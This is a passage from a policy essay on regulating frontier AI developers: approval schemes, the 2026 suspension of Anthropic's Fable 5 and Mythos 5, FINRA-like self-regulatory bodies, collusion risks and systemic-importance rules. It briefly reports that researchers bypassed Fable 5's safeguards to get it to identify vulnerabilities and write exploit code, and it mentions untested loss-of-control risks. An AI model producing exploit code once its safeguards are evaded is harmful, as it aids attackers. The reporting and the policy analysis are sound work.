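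Another condition is that the harms are understood well enough to test for. Carpenter and Ezell doubted this in 2024. By 2026 the condition held for some risks but not others. Government evaluators can measure how well a model breaks into computers, but no agreed test exists for whether a model would resist human control in circumstances nobody has tried. In the inequality above, *s* might be high for hacking and low for loss of control.

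Carpenter and Ezell also point out that AI risks can spread, and that many companies share in building and using a system. A bad drug usually harms only the patient who takes it, but an attacker with a capable model can harm people who have never used it. This makes premarket control more valuable. It is also harder, because an agency that examines only the developer may miss what others later do with the model. Carpenter and Ezell think experience with other kinds of regulation, and better tests, could solve some of these problems.

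*Certified Safe* (2024), which cites their paper, is more favourable to approval regulation and argues that governments should seriously consider it. But it too lists preparations governments should make before applying it to frontier models.

Two years later, the developers proposed schemes of their own. OpenAI published a blueprint for federal regulation on 2 June 2026, and Anthropic published its proposal eight days later. According to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026), OpenAI wanted civilian scientists at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to oversee safety, while the White House had put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating risks. The main difference between the two developers' schemes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), is that the government could block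 a model under Anthropic's, while OpenAI's evaluator could not.

Amodei's essay compares frontier models to aircraft, which can kill many people if badly designed or operated. He wants regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with mandatory tests and the power to block or reverse a release. He also says that models may soon look more like nuclear materials than aircraft, and would then need tougher rules.

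Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would cover developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ calculations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. An independent evaluator would see the developer's unredacted risk report, test the most capable models, and publish its own opinion.

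Anthropic proposes letting an agency act if a developer has not published the required reports, if the evaluator was unqualified or lacked time or access, or if the developer or evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could fine the developer, forbid further releases until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use.

The framework's control over releases is weaker than the comparison with aviation suggests. The FAA certifies an airliner's design before it carries passengers, but the framework does not require the government's consent before each release. It is closer to the drug law of 1938 than to that of 1962. One of its optional safeguards against overreach would make it weaker than either in one respect, because the agency could not act on its own assessment of risk. Such a rule would have prevented Frances Kelsey from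 holding up thalidomide at the FDA. If an evaluator wrongly declared a model safe, an agency bound by the rule would have no grounds to intervene, even if its own scientists were worried.

Much would therefore depend on the evaluators. Anthropic recognises that developers may shop around for a lenient one, and suggests that the government rate evaluators, assign the best ones at random in important cases, and pay them from a common fund. These are good ideas, and I would make them compulsory if the agency is not going to exercise its own judgment.

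Critics suspect Anthropic's motives. Trump's adviser David Sacks had accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". A large company can indeed afford tests that would ruin a small one, although the revenue and spending thresholds exempt small companies. Braithwaite (2005) also notes that the harshest powers, at the peak of a regulatory pyramid, are expensive for the state.

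### Two models held back

Two days after Anthropic published its proposal, the government stopped one of its models without any such law.

Relations between the Trump administration and Anthropic were already bad. In February 2026 Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company sought to exclude autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance from its contract with the Pentagon. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk. On 2 June, however, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and ruled out compulsory federal licensing.

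Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It released Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export-control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order barred every foreign national from both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, called this the first known American use of export controls for such a purpose.

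The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models already on the market could do the same. If that is right, shutting down Fable 5 protected nobody from this technique. Anthropic had the most to lose, but it named the models it tested, so others could check its finding.

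On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for tests. Fortune (2026) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, a statement too vague for another developer to act on.

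Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that two White House offices had meanwhile asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few approved partners, the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials were worried because GPT-5.6's abilities resembled those of Mythos. OpenAI agreed, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the company did not prefer this arrangement for the long term. According to the Miami Herald, he said the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

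CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington. On 7 July, OpenAI announced that it would release the model two days later. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called this a green light from the government. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* cites a source who said the government had cautioned OpenAI against releasing the model without approval.

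| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| When the government stepped in | Three days after release | Before general release |
| What it used | A binding export-control order | A request |
| Who lost access | Everyone, though the order covered only foreign nationals | Everyone except approved customers |
| How it ended | Controls lifted on 30 June, after a new filter and several promises | General release on 9 July, after more tests |

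When officials hold a model back informally, there is no order for the company to appeal or the public to read. The reasons for later delays also become hard to judge. In November 2026, for example, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Outsiders have little way of knowing whether officials encouraged a pause like this.

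### A working threat with nothing beneath it

These events can be read as a success for the pyramid and for Braithwaite's view, restated in *Limits on Violence; Limits on Responsive Regulatory Theory*, that a regulator with a tough peak will rarely need it. The government used its peak once, against Anthropic, and less than two weeks later OpenAI complied with a mere request. Both companies then worked closely with government testers. A source told Axios that OpenAI had been cooperating since before the order against Anthropic, so fear does not fully explain its cooperation, but Altman's complaint suggests the company would have preferred to release its model sooner.

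This case also shows the sanction gap. American officials had few options between a request and an order that took a model away from everyone. Unlike the Australian broadcasting regulator, the American government used its drastic power, over what seems to have been a minor flaw. An authority with so few options may do too little or too much, depending on who is in charge at the time.

A threat also has to distinguish careful companies from careless ones. The one-shot condition, G ≤ pS, assumed that a company which complies faces no sanction. If the government sometimes punishes compliant companies as well, the condition becomes

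**G ≤ (p₁ − p₀)S**

where *p₁* is the chance of a sanction after a breach and *p₀* the chance without one. Suppose a shutdown costs a company $500 million. If careless releases lead to a shutdown 10 percent of the time and careful ones never do, the threat outweighs any gain from carelessness of up to $50 million. If careful releases lead to one 8 percent of the time, it outweighs only $10 million. The shutdown is just as painful, but most of its deterrent effect has gone.

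Anthropic says it spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards with the American government, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute and private experts before the launch. It still received the order. Other developers may have concluded that early cooperation offers little protection, or that they should stay on good terms with the administration. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump official, who could not tell whether the order was a legal attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought the company had provoked the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

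Export controls may also be less effective at stopping a product next time. They kept American customers from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell Americans from foreigners. A developer that verifies nationality could obey the same order and keep serving Americans. Anthropic could also withdraw Fable 5 within hours because the model ran on computers that it or its partners controlled. Nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of private machines. The power to stop a product after release is therefore least useful for such models, which makes the case for approval before release strongest for them.

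Congress could add steps short of withdrawal. An agency might first order a developer to fix a flaw by a certain date, then to switch off the affected feature, then to limit the model to vetted customers, and finally to withdraw it. For emergencies, one safeguard Anthropic suggests would let an agency act immediately, but the order would expire after a fixed period unless a court upheld it. Under that rule the government could still have stopped Fable 5 on a Friday evening, but it would soon have had to explain the danger to a judge.

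## How the number and size of firms changes oversight

In June 2026, American officials held back three of the most capable new AI models by dealing with two companies. They could hardly have done that in an industry of a thousand developers. A regulator can reach a few firms more easily, but those firms may also find it easier to influence the regulator or make deals with one another.

### Measuring concentration

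Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of the firms' percentage shares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, the index is

**40² + 30² + 20² + 10² = 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000**

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and an industry of 100 equal firms scores 100. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so in a market that scores about 3,000, a firm with a 40 percent share contributes more than half of the total. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score, which is about 3.3 for this market. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

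There is little public data on frontier AI. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that at the end of 2025 Anthropic received 40 percent of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent. The squares of those shares add up to 2,770, and the remaining 12 percent could add at most 144, so the market was about as concentrated as the four-firm example. These figures are only a rough guide because they are a year old, leave out consumers and come from a firm that owns part of Anthropic.

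Three companies can dominate a market without having much market power, which is the ability to charge more than competition would normally allow. OpenAI led the market with a 50 percent share in 2023, according to Menlo, but lost its lead within two years. New competitors also keep appearing. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

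The index is also a poor guide to how many firms a regulator must watch. A market of four equal firms scores 2,500. A market where one firm has half the sales and fifty firms have 1 percent each scores 2,550, but the regulator has 51 firms to inspect instead of four. For catastrophic risks, the number of firms matters more than their shares, because a developer with few customers can still train a dangerous model. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, expects that a regulatory body for frontier developers would have perhaps a dozen members.

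### What a small industry makes easier

A regulator that oversees only a dozen companies can know each one well. With 120 inspectors, it could keep a team of ten at each. American workplace inspectors each had more than 1,500 sites, too many to know well. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) similarly argues that because only a few firms build frontier systems, the government can get a fairly clear view of them without a huge expansion of the state.

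Small groups also find it easier to keep agreements. In a standard economic model, *n* equal firms agree to share a profit of 1 in every round. A firm that cheats takes the whole profit once, after which the agreement collapses and nobody earns anything. With a discount factor of *w*, keeping the agreement is worth (1/*n*)/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth 1. Firms therefore keep the agreement when

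**w ≥ 1 − 1/n**

With Scholz's factor of 0.8 for an average company, up to five firms can sustain the agreement, while twelve would need a factor of about 0.92. Much the same logic applies whether the firms have agreed to test their products carefully or to keep prices high, so an industry well suited to self-regulation is also well suited to a cartel.

Even so, an industry with few firms can have too many for voluntary restraint. In the earlier free-riding example, ten firms shared the $10 million of benefit from one firm's $4 million of spending. If only three firms shared it, each would receive $3.3 million, which is still less than the cost. The spending would pay for itself only in an industry of one or two firms. This fits Thomas's report that OpenAI cut the time it spent on safety testing before releases because of competition.

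A small number of firms can also weaken the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite saw that repeated dealings help a regulator and a firm cooperate but also make capture easier, because the same few people meet year after year. In *Rewards and Regulation*, Braithwaite (2002) adds that a company in a contestable market tries to beat its competitors, while one that faces a single regulator, or shares a market with few others, is more likely to game the rules.

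Concentration also makes punishment harder. Closing one of 3,000 brokers causes its customers some inconvenience. Closing the largest firm in the four-firm example would remove 40 percent of supply, so the government would be reluctant to do it, and the firm would know that. The expected sanction, S in the one-shot condition, may therefore be smallest for the largest firms.

### Nuclear operators inspect one another

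Nuclear power is the best example of a small industry policing itself. The operators' institute mentioned earlier dates from 1979, the year of the Three Mile Island accident. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard account of the institute, takes its title from the operators' belief that an accident at any plant could close all the others.

The institute sends teams that include experienced staff from other operators to inspect each plant. They watch people work, read the paperwork and grade the plant. The grades stay confidential, but the institute discusses them at a private meeting of chief executives, which is unpleasant for those whose plants are among the worst. A poor grade can also raise an operator's insurance premiums. Chemical companies in Responsible Care held meetings too, but for years they mostly graded themselves.

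Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the decade after the accident. The institute probably contributed, but the government regulator was also tightening its rules and operators were gaining experience. Rees's evidence about how peer pressure worked inside companies is stronger than any estimate of how many accidents it prevented.

The industry also had advantages besides its size. Most operators were regional monopolies, so an engineer who taught another company how to run a safer plant was not helping a competitor. The institute could also rely on the government's power to close plants. Frontier AI developers share the operators' fear of an accident at another company, but they compete for the same customers and researchers. An OpenAI inspector who spent two weeks in Google's laboratory would learn things that Google wants to keep secret. A neutral body with its own full-time inspectors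 would therefore work better for AI than inspection by rivals.

### Dealers who avoided odd eighths

The Nasdaq stock market shows what can happen when members of an industry cooperate too closely. In the early 1990s, dealers quoted share prices in eighths of a dollar. They offered to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and kept the difference, known as the spread. The spread could be as small as 12.5 cents if dealers used every eighth, but no smaller than 25 cents if they used only even eighths.

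Christie and Schultz (1994) found in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* that market makers almost never quoted odd eighths for 70 of 100 actively traded stocks, including Apple. Trading activity and other ordinary influences on spreads did not explain the pattern. An investor who bought and later sold 1,000 shares would pay $250 at the wider spread instead of $125.

Newspapers reported the finding on 26 and 27 May 1994. On 27 May, dealers in several large stocks, including Microsoft, suddenly began using odd eighths, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Dealers in Apple did the same on the next trading day. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (Christie, Harris and Schultz, 1994) found that virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft made the change together.

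Godek (1996), in *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes*, attributed this to preference trading rather than collusion. In preference trading, brokers send orders to a favoured dealer who promises to match the best price. A dealer who narrows the spread therefore wins little extra business, so dealers may keep it wide without colluding. Preference trading probably weakened competition, but it cannot easily explain why quotes changed on the day the story reached the newspapers.

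Popular stocks often had dozens of dealers, far more than the simple cartel model allows. They could cooperate partly because everyone could see who had quoted which price. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003) argue that dealers could identify a rival who narrowed the spread and then harass it or refuse to trade with it. Consistent with this argument, the study found that dealers used odd price steps more often when they could quote anonymously. Even a large group can therefore collude if its members can easily catch and punish one another.

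The National Association of Securities Dealers was responsible for policing these dealers. It was a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body that writes and enforces binding rules for its members under a government supervisor. It also ran the Nasdaq market. In 1996 its supervisor, the SEC, censured it for failing to enforce its rules. Dealers' firms paid about $1 billion to settle investors' claims. According to Thomas, the SEC also required more diverse governing boards, including seats for the public. Two finance professors had exposed the problem using price data.

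### The banks that set LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an interest rate that determined payments on hundreds of trillions of dollars of loans and other contracts. Each morning a small panel of banks reported what it would cost them to borrow. For the dollar rate, the panel usually had 16 banks, and the administrator discarded the four highest and four lowest reports and averaged the other eight.

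A bank could profit by reporting a slightly false rate. If one of the middle eight reports rose by 0.04 percentage points and remained among them, the average rose by 0.005 points. On a three-month, $50 billion contract, that was worth $625,000. Traders at several banks asked colleagues who submitted the rates, and sometimes counterparts at other banks, to help them. During the financial crisis, some banks also reported low rates to avoid looking weak.

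The British Bankers' Association, a trade association, ran the Libor system, and until 2013 British law did not treat submitting a rate as a regulated activity. Officials at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York recommended reforms to the Bank of England in 2008, but large penalties began only in 2012, eventually reaching about $9 billion worldwide.

The LIBOR panel had about as many members as a frontier AI body might have, but its small size did not make supervision effective. The banks reported their own estimates, and there were few actual loans to check them against. AI developers that report their own safety test results pose a similar problem. Even a regulator that oversees only 16 firms needs evidence that the firms did not produce themselves.

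The penalties also show that a government may be tempted to spare a large firm but can still escalate later. In 2012 the American government accepted a guilty plea from the Japanese subsidiary of UBS, a Swiss bank, and agreed not to prosecute the parent company. In 2015 it decided that UBS had broken that agreement, and the parent pleaded guilty. That plea made the earlier leniency look less like a permanent exemption, but it came years after the manipulation.

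### What a supervisor adds

*Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) models a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) that polices fraud. The SRO decides how often to investigate its members and how heavily to punish those it catches. Members then compete for customers by offering contracts. Because the SRO maximises its members' welfare, it investigates less often than customers would like. Weak enforcement also gives members some of the profits of a monopoly, even if they otherwise compete.

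The government can add its own investigations, though these may be more expensive than those of the self-regulatory organization (SRO). Suppose customers want the SRO to investigate 8 percent of transactions, the SRO prefers 2 percent, and the government would step in if the rate fell below 6 percent. The SRO then investigates 6 percent, just enough to keep the government out. The threat of government intervention deters lax enforcement without the government investigating anyone, much like the "benign big gun" at the top of the enforcement pyramid.

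*Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* tested the model in a laboratory experiment and found that people largely behaved as it predicted. But participants in an experiment know the rules, while in real life members may doubt that the government will act, and the government may not know how often the SRO investigates. Van Koten describes SROs' overall performance as mixed and notes that in theory they have reasons to cover up violations they detect.

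Self-regulation can also weaken other checks on firms. *Reputations, Investigations and Self Regulation* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2007) shows that investigations by a self-regulatory organization (SRO) can displace reputational penalties and leave customers worse off. If an AI developer's customers treated an SRO's approval as proof of safety, they might stop asking the developer difficult questions.

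### Proposals for an AI version of FINRA

In the summer of 2026, several proposals used the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) as their model. FINRA succeeded the National Association of Securities Dealers and oversees American brokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Firms must belong to it to do business. It writes rules, inspects members, and can fine, suspend or permanently bar them. Members can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court.

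Google published its version, a "frontier AI regulatory organization", in *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026). Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, followed in July with *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body that would report to the SEC. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) gives the most detailed design.

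| | Members | Board | Supervisor | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Developers whose models pass set benchmarks | Would include independent experts and open-source representatives | The federal government; no agency named | None at first; later, no American release without passing the tests |
| Google | Developers of frontier models | Independent directors and industry representatives | Possibly Commerce, Treasury or Energy | None specified |
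| Bessent plan | Not public | Not public | SEC | Not public |
| Thomas | Developers above a computing threshold; foreign firms must comply but cannot vote | Independent members outnumber industry's by two or three | A new agency within Commerce | Extra tests and monitoring by the SRO; fines and suspensions by the supervisor |

Hassabis proposes that developers voluntarily share models up to 30 days before release. The tests would become compulsory once they had proved reliable, and a new body could coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough. Google proposes starting with yearly audits of whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Companies could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, which would then go confidentially to the new body. Confidentiality sensibly protects trade secrets, but it would leave the public with little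 way to tell whether the body was doing its job.

Thomas pays more attention to enforcement. The supervisor would approve every rule the self-regulatory organization (SRO) writes. It could also order the SRO to write a rule by a deadline, and impose its own if the SRO's response was inadequate. It could punish developers directly or sanction the SRO for neglecting its duties. These powers would make the government's threat in the DeMarzo model more credible. They would also let the supervisor escalate without taking an AI model away from millions of users.

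Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year. The administration circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory organization, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that the effort stalled. The government has so far relied on the voluntary accord, which has no comparable body.

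### From 3,000 members to a dozen

FINRA has more than 3,000 members, so an AI equivalent with a dozen would be a very different institution. Thomas thinks having fewer members would make supervision easier, since a fraudster like Bernie Madoff can hide among thousands of brokers more easily than a laboratory can hide among twelve. He also thinks large developers would gain little by writing rules that are expensive to follow to keep out newcomers, because training a frontier model already costs so much.

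But a dozen members would have more influence over their regulator. FINRA's budget is about $1.3 billion, an average of roughly $430,000 per member, and FINRA can survive the loss of almost any one of them. If a dozen AI developers shared the cost equally, each would provide a twelfth of the budget. Thomas proposes charging the companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to all their customers. That should make it harder for one developer to threaten the regulator's income, though some developers supply computing power themselves.

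The board creates a similar difficulty. Thomas originally proposed a seat for each member, but later preferred elected industry seats. With a dozen members, giving each a seat would require at least 13 independent directors for an independent majority, making a board of at least 25. By comparison, FINRA has 12 public and 10 industry governors. Elected seats would keep the board smaller, but with so few voters, three or four developers could form a bloc that decides most elections. Thomas would therefore require new independent directors to win majority support from both the industry directors and the sitting independent ones. This rule would keep out obvious partisans, but it would also let the industry directors veto any candidate they consider too tough.

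FINRA's record gives some cause for concern. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a consulting firm that identified at least 13 brokerages that deserved a new "restricted" label for risky firms, but FINRA applied it to none in the first year. A former head of enforcement said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. An AI body whose members are all large would need penalties that deter such companies from the start.

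### Objections and rival designs

In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare an industry-funded evaluator to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. They worry that independent directors may drift towards the industry's view as their interests change. They would pay for safety standards entirely with money from outside the industry, let developers fund shared testing equipment, and have institutions with a public purpose run the evaluations. This would protect the standards better than a majority of independent directors could, though someone would have to find the money every year.

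The choice of what to regulate can also favour the industry. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* argues that Google is helping to define which AI problems count as harm. Under Google's plan, a special regulator would deal with cyberattacks and dangerous weapons, while existing laws would cover most everyday uses. There are good reasons to start with catastrophic risks, but a company should not make the final decision on which risks count as catastrophic. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, would give self-regulatory organisations (SROs) a narrow role under public oversight.

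Some critics fear too much government control. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. An analysis from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes how Congress gradually expanded the SEC's power over self-regulatory organizations after 1934, especially in 1975. The Constitution requires public control over a private body that can exclude firms from a market, but that control adds the procedures and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation goes further and argues that FINRA is unconstitutional because its leaders are not appointed as the Constitution requires for officials with executive power.

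Cato suggests several smaller bodies instead, each specialising in one danger and answering to an existing agency. One for cyberattacks might report to the federal cybersecurity agency, and another for biological risks to the health department. The government would keep the power to block a model or impose a heavy penalty. Specialists might write better tests, but a developer would face several regulators, and they could miss a danger that none of them covered.

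Private regulators could also compete. In *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the government sets the results it wants, such as high confidence that a model cannot help terrorists make biological weapons, and licenses private companies to achieve them. Developers must buy regulation from one of these companies but can choose which. The companies compete to offer lower costs and better methods, and the government can revoke the licence of any that lets standards slip. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

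Hadfield and Clark recognise that competition between regulators requires many customers. If 1,000 equal companies divide their business among five regulators, each regulator has 200 clients and loses 0.5 percent of its income when one leaves. If a dozen developers do the same, each regulator has two or three clients and loses around 40 percent of its income when one leaves. A developer could then get lenient treatment just by saying it might switch regulators. Regulatory markets therefore suit the many companies that use AI, in banking or medicine for example, better than the few that train frontier models.

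Ball proposes that developers who volunteer for private oversight be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. This would give companies a reason to join without a mandate. But a developer with little fear of lawsuits could stay out, and the public would lose some of its right to sue those that joined. Thomas objects that such voluntary schemes cannot stop the race between developers, since any developer can decline to take part.

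### When cooperation looks like a cartel

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together to improve safety. The same day, Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly said they agreed. Six days later, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow development, which would make paid subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

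The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, and leaders who express similar opinions in public have not necessarily made one. None of the leaders promised in those statements to delay a particular product. But the Nasdaq case shows why courts should not require a signed contract, since competitors who can watch one another closely may not need one. Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, an activity that American antitrust law generally protects.

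Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver covering some conversations about safety. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law to begin safety work. Both have a point, because a company can improve its own tests alone, but a joint delay requires companies to discuss subjects that antitrust law discourages rivals from discussing.

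An SRO with a legal mandate could make such coordination lawful. Until Congress acts, Thomas suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, to sponsor a voluntary agreement with protection from antitrust claims. But companies could use the same protection to delay a cheaper competitor or keep prices up. An exemption should cover only specified safety measures, expire unless the government renews it, and exclude any discussion of prices or customers. A public authority should also approve each joint slowdown and publish its reasons, so that the companies do not decide for themselves when limiting competition serves the public.

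### Bringing in a third party

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed tripartism to counter regulatory capture. A public interest group would see all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with a firm, and have the same power as the regulator to sue or prosecute. If officials agreed to ignore a breach, the group could still take the firm to court.

A firm would then have to capture both the regulator and the group. Suppose it has a 30 percent chance of capturing each. If the two chances are independent, it has a 9 percent chance of capturing both. If the same donors or future employers influence the regulator and the group, that chance could be close to 30 percent. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore wanted groups to compete for the role, so that a more active group could replace one that had become complacent.

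Independent experts may be hard to find in AI, where many specialists have worked for a developer, hope to, or depend on money from people who own shares in one. Nguyen and colleagues would reserve seats for public interest organisations and allied governments, and impose conflict-of-interest rules on evaluators. A seat alone would fall well short of tripartism, because a large company is unlikely to fear a representative who can be outvoted, has not seen the test results and cannot go to court.

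Full access has drawbacks too. Some test results could help an attacker, and others are trade secrets. A few representatives with security clearances could see the dangerous details, while other groups get a summary and the regulator's reasons for its decision. Groups may also demand more safety than the public would be willing to pay for, or threaten to sue to win concessions on other subjects. These risks would be smaller if groups could ask a court to review a decision but could not block a release themselves. Court review would still make it harder for a developer and its regulator to settle everything in private.

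## How a firm's place in the network changes oversight

The effect of a firm's failure depends on its network position, meaning how many other firms depend on it and how hard it would be to replace. Large firms are often central in this sense, but some small ones are too. A regulator therefore can't work out the effect of a failure just from the number of firms in the industry.

### The piston ring factory

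In July 2007 an earthquake damaged a factory in Kashiwazaki, Japan, where a company called Riken made about half of the piston rings in Japanese cars. A piston ring costs a dollar or two. Within days Toyota had stopped all its Japanese assembly plants, and most other Japanese carmakers had stopped or slowed production. Other companies made piston rings, but theirs would not fit engines designed around Riken's, and the carmakers kept few parts in stock. They sent hundreds of workers to help repair the factory, which restarted in about a week.

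Riken was tiny compared with Toyota, so its size gave no warning. Its market share was a better clue, but a baker with half the sales in a town has the same share, and the baker's customers can buy bread elsewhere the next morning. A rough estimate of the damage from a firm's failure is

**damage = n × d × t**

where *n* is the number of firms that depend on it, *d* is what each of them loses per day, and *t* is the number of days each needs to find a substitute. Suppose a payroll company has 10,000 customers, each of which would lose $1,000 a day for two days. Its failure would cost them $20 million. A valve maker with only 20 customers, each losing $1 million a day for a month, would cost its customers $600 million, even if its own sales were much smaller. The formula leaves out the customers' own customers, so it understates the damage when trouble spreads further.

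### Extra capital for the most connected banks

The most developed rule that ties regulation to network position applies to banks. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee added a capital surcharge for banks whose failure would damage the world economy. Its *Global systemically important banks* explains how supervisors score banks on 13 indicators. A bank's score on each indicator is its share of the total for a large sample of banks, multiplied by 10,000, so a bank with 3 percent of the total gets 300 basis points.

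The indicators fall into five categories, each worth 20 percent of the final score. The last column of the table gives the scores of an imaginary bank.

| Category | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 200 |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued | 300 |
| Substitutability | Payments, assets held for clients, underwriting and trading volume | 250 |
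| Complexity | Privately negotiated derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale | 150 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad | 100 |

The bank's final score is the average:

**(200 + 300 + 250 + 150 + 100) ÷ 5 = 200**

Any bank that scores 130 or more goes into a bucket, and the Basel Committee's *Systemically important bank buffers* lists the surcharge for each bucket. The surcharge is a percentage of the bank's risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and other assets, each multiplied by a risk weight. The number of banks in each bucket comes from a Chinese news report, 第一财经's *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026).

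| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Banks, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0 percent | 16 |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5 percent | 7 |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0 percent | 5 |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5 percent | 1 (JPMorgan Chase) |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5 percent | 0 |

With a score of 200, the imaginary bank falls into the lowest bucket. If it has €500 billion of risk-weighted assets, it needs an extra €5 billion of capital. The top bucket is left empty to discourage the largest banks from growing into it.

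The score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail. A careful bank therefore faces the same capital surcharge as a reckless one in the same position. The sanctions pyramid treats a firm more harshly because of its conduct, whereas the surcharge is not a punishment. If one bank's failure would cost the economy €10 billion and another's €50 billion, the second must be one-fifth as likely to fail for the expected losses to be equal, and holding more capital is one way to make its failure less likely.

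The rule measures network position imperfectly. Substitutability is the category closest to the problem at Riken, yet the Basel Committee caps it at 500 points because the category was affecting banks that dominate payments, underwriting or custody (holding assets for clients) more than the Committee had intended. The 2019 edition of the Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives a hypothetical example of a bank that holds a fifth of all assets in custody. The cap reduces the bank's substitutability score from 837 to 500 and its final score from 350 to 283, which lowers its surcharge from 2 percent to 1.5 percent.

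The cap matters even more for a small bank that nobody could replace. If it had the maximum 500 points for substitutability and almost none in the other categories, its final score would be about 100, too low for the list. It might not even be scored, since the sample is mainly the 75 largest banks. Supervisors can use their judgement to add a bank to the list, but the Committee expects them to do this rarely. A regulator who copied the formula for AI could easily miss the industry's equivalent of Riken.

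### Smaller on 31 December

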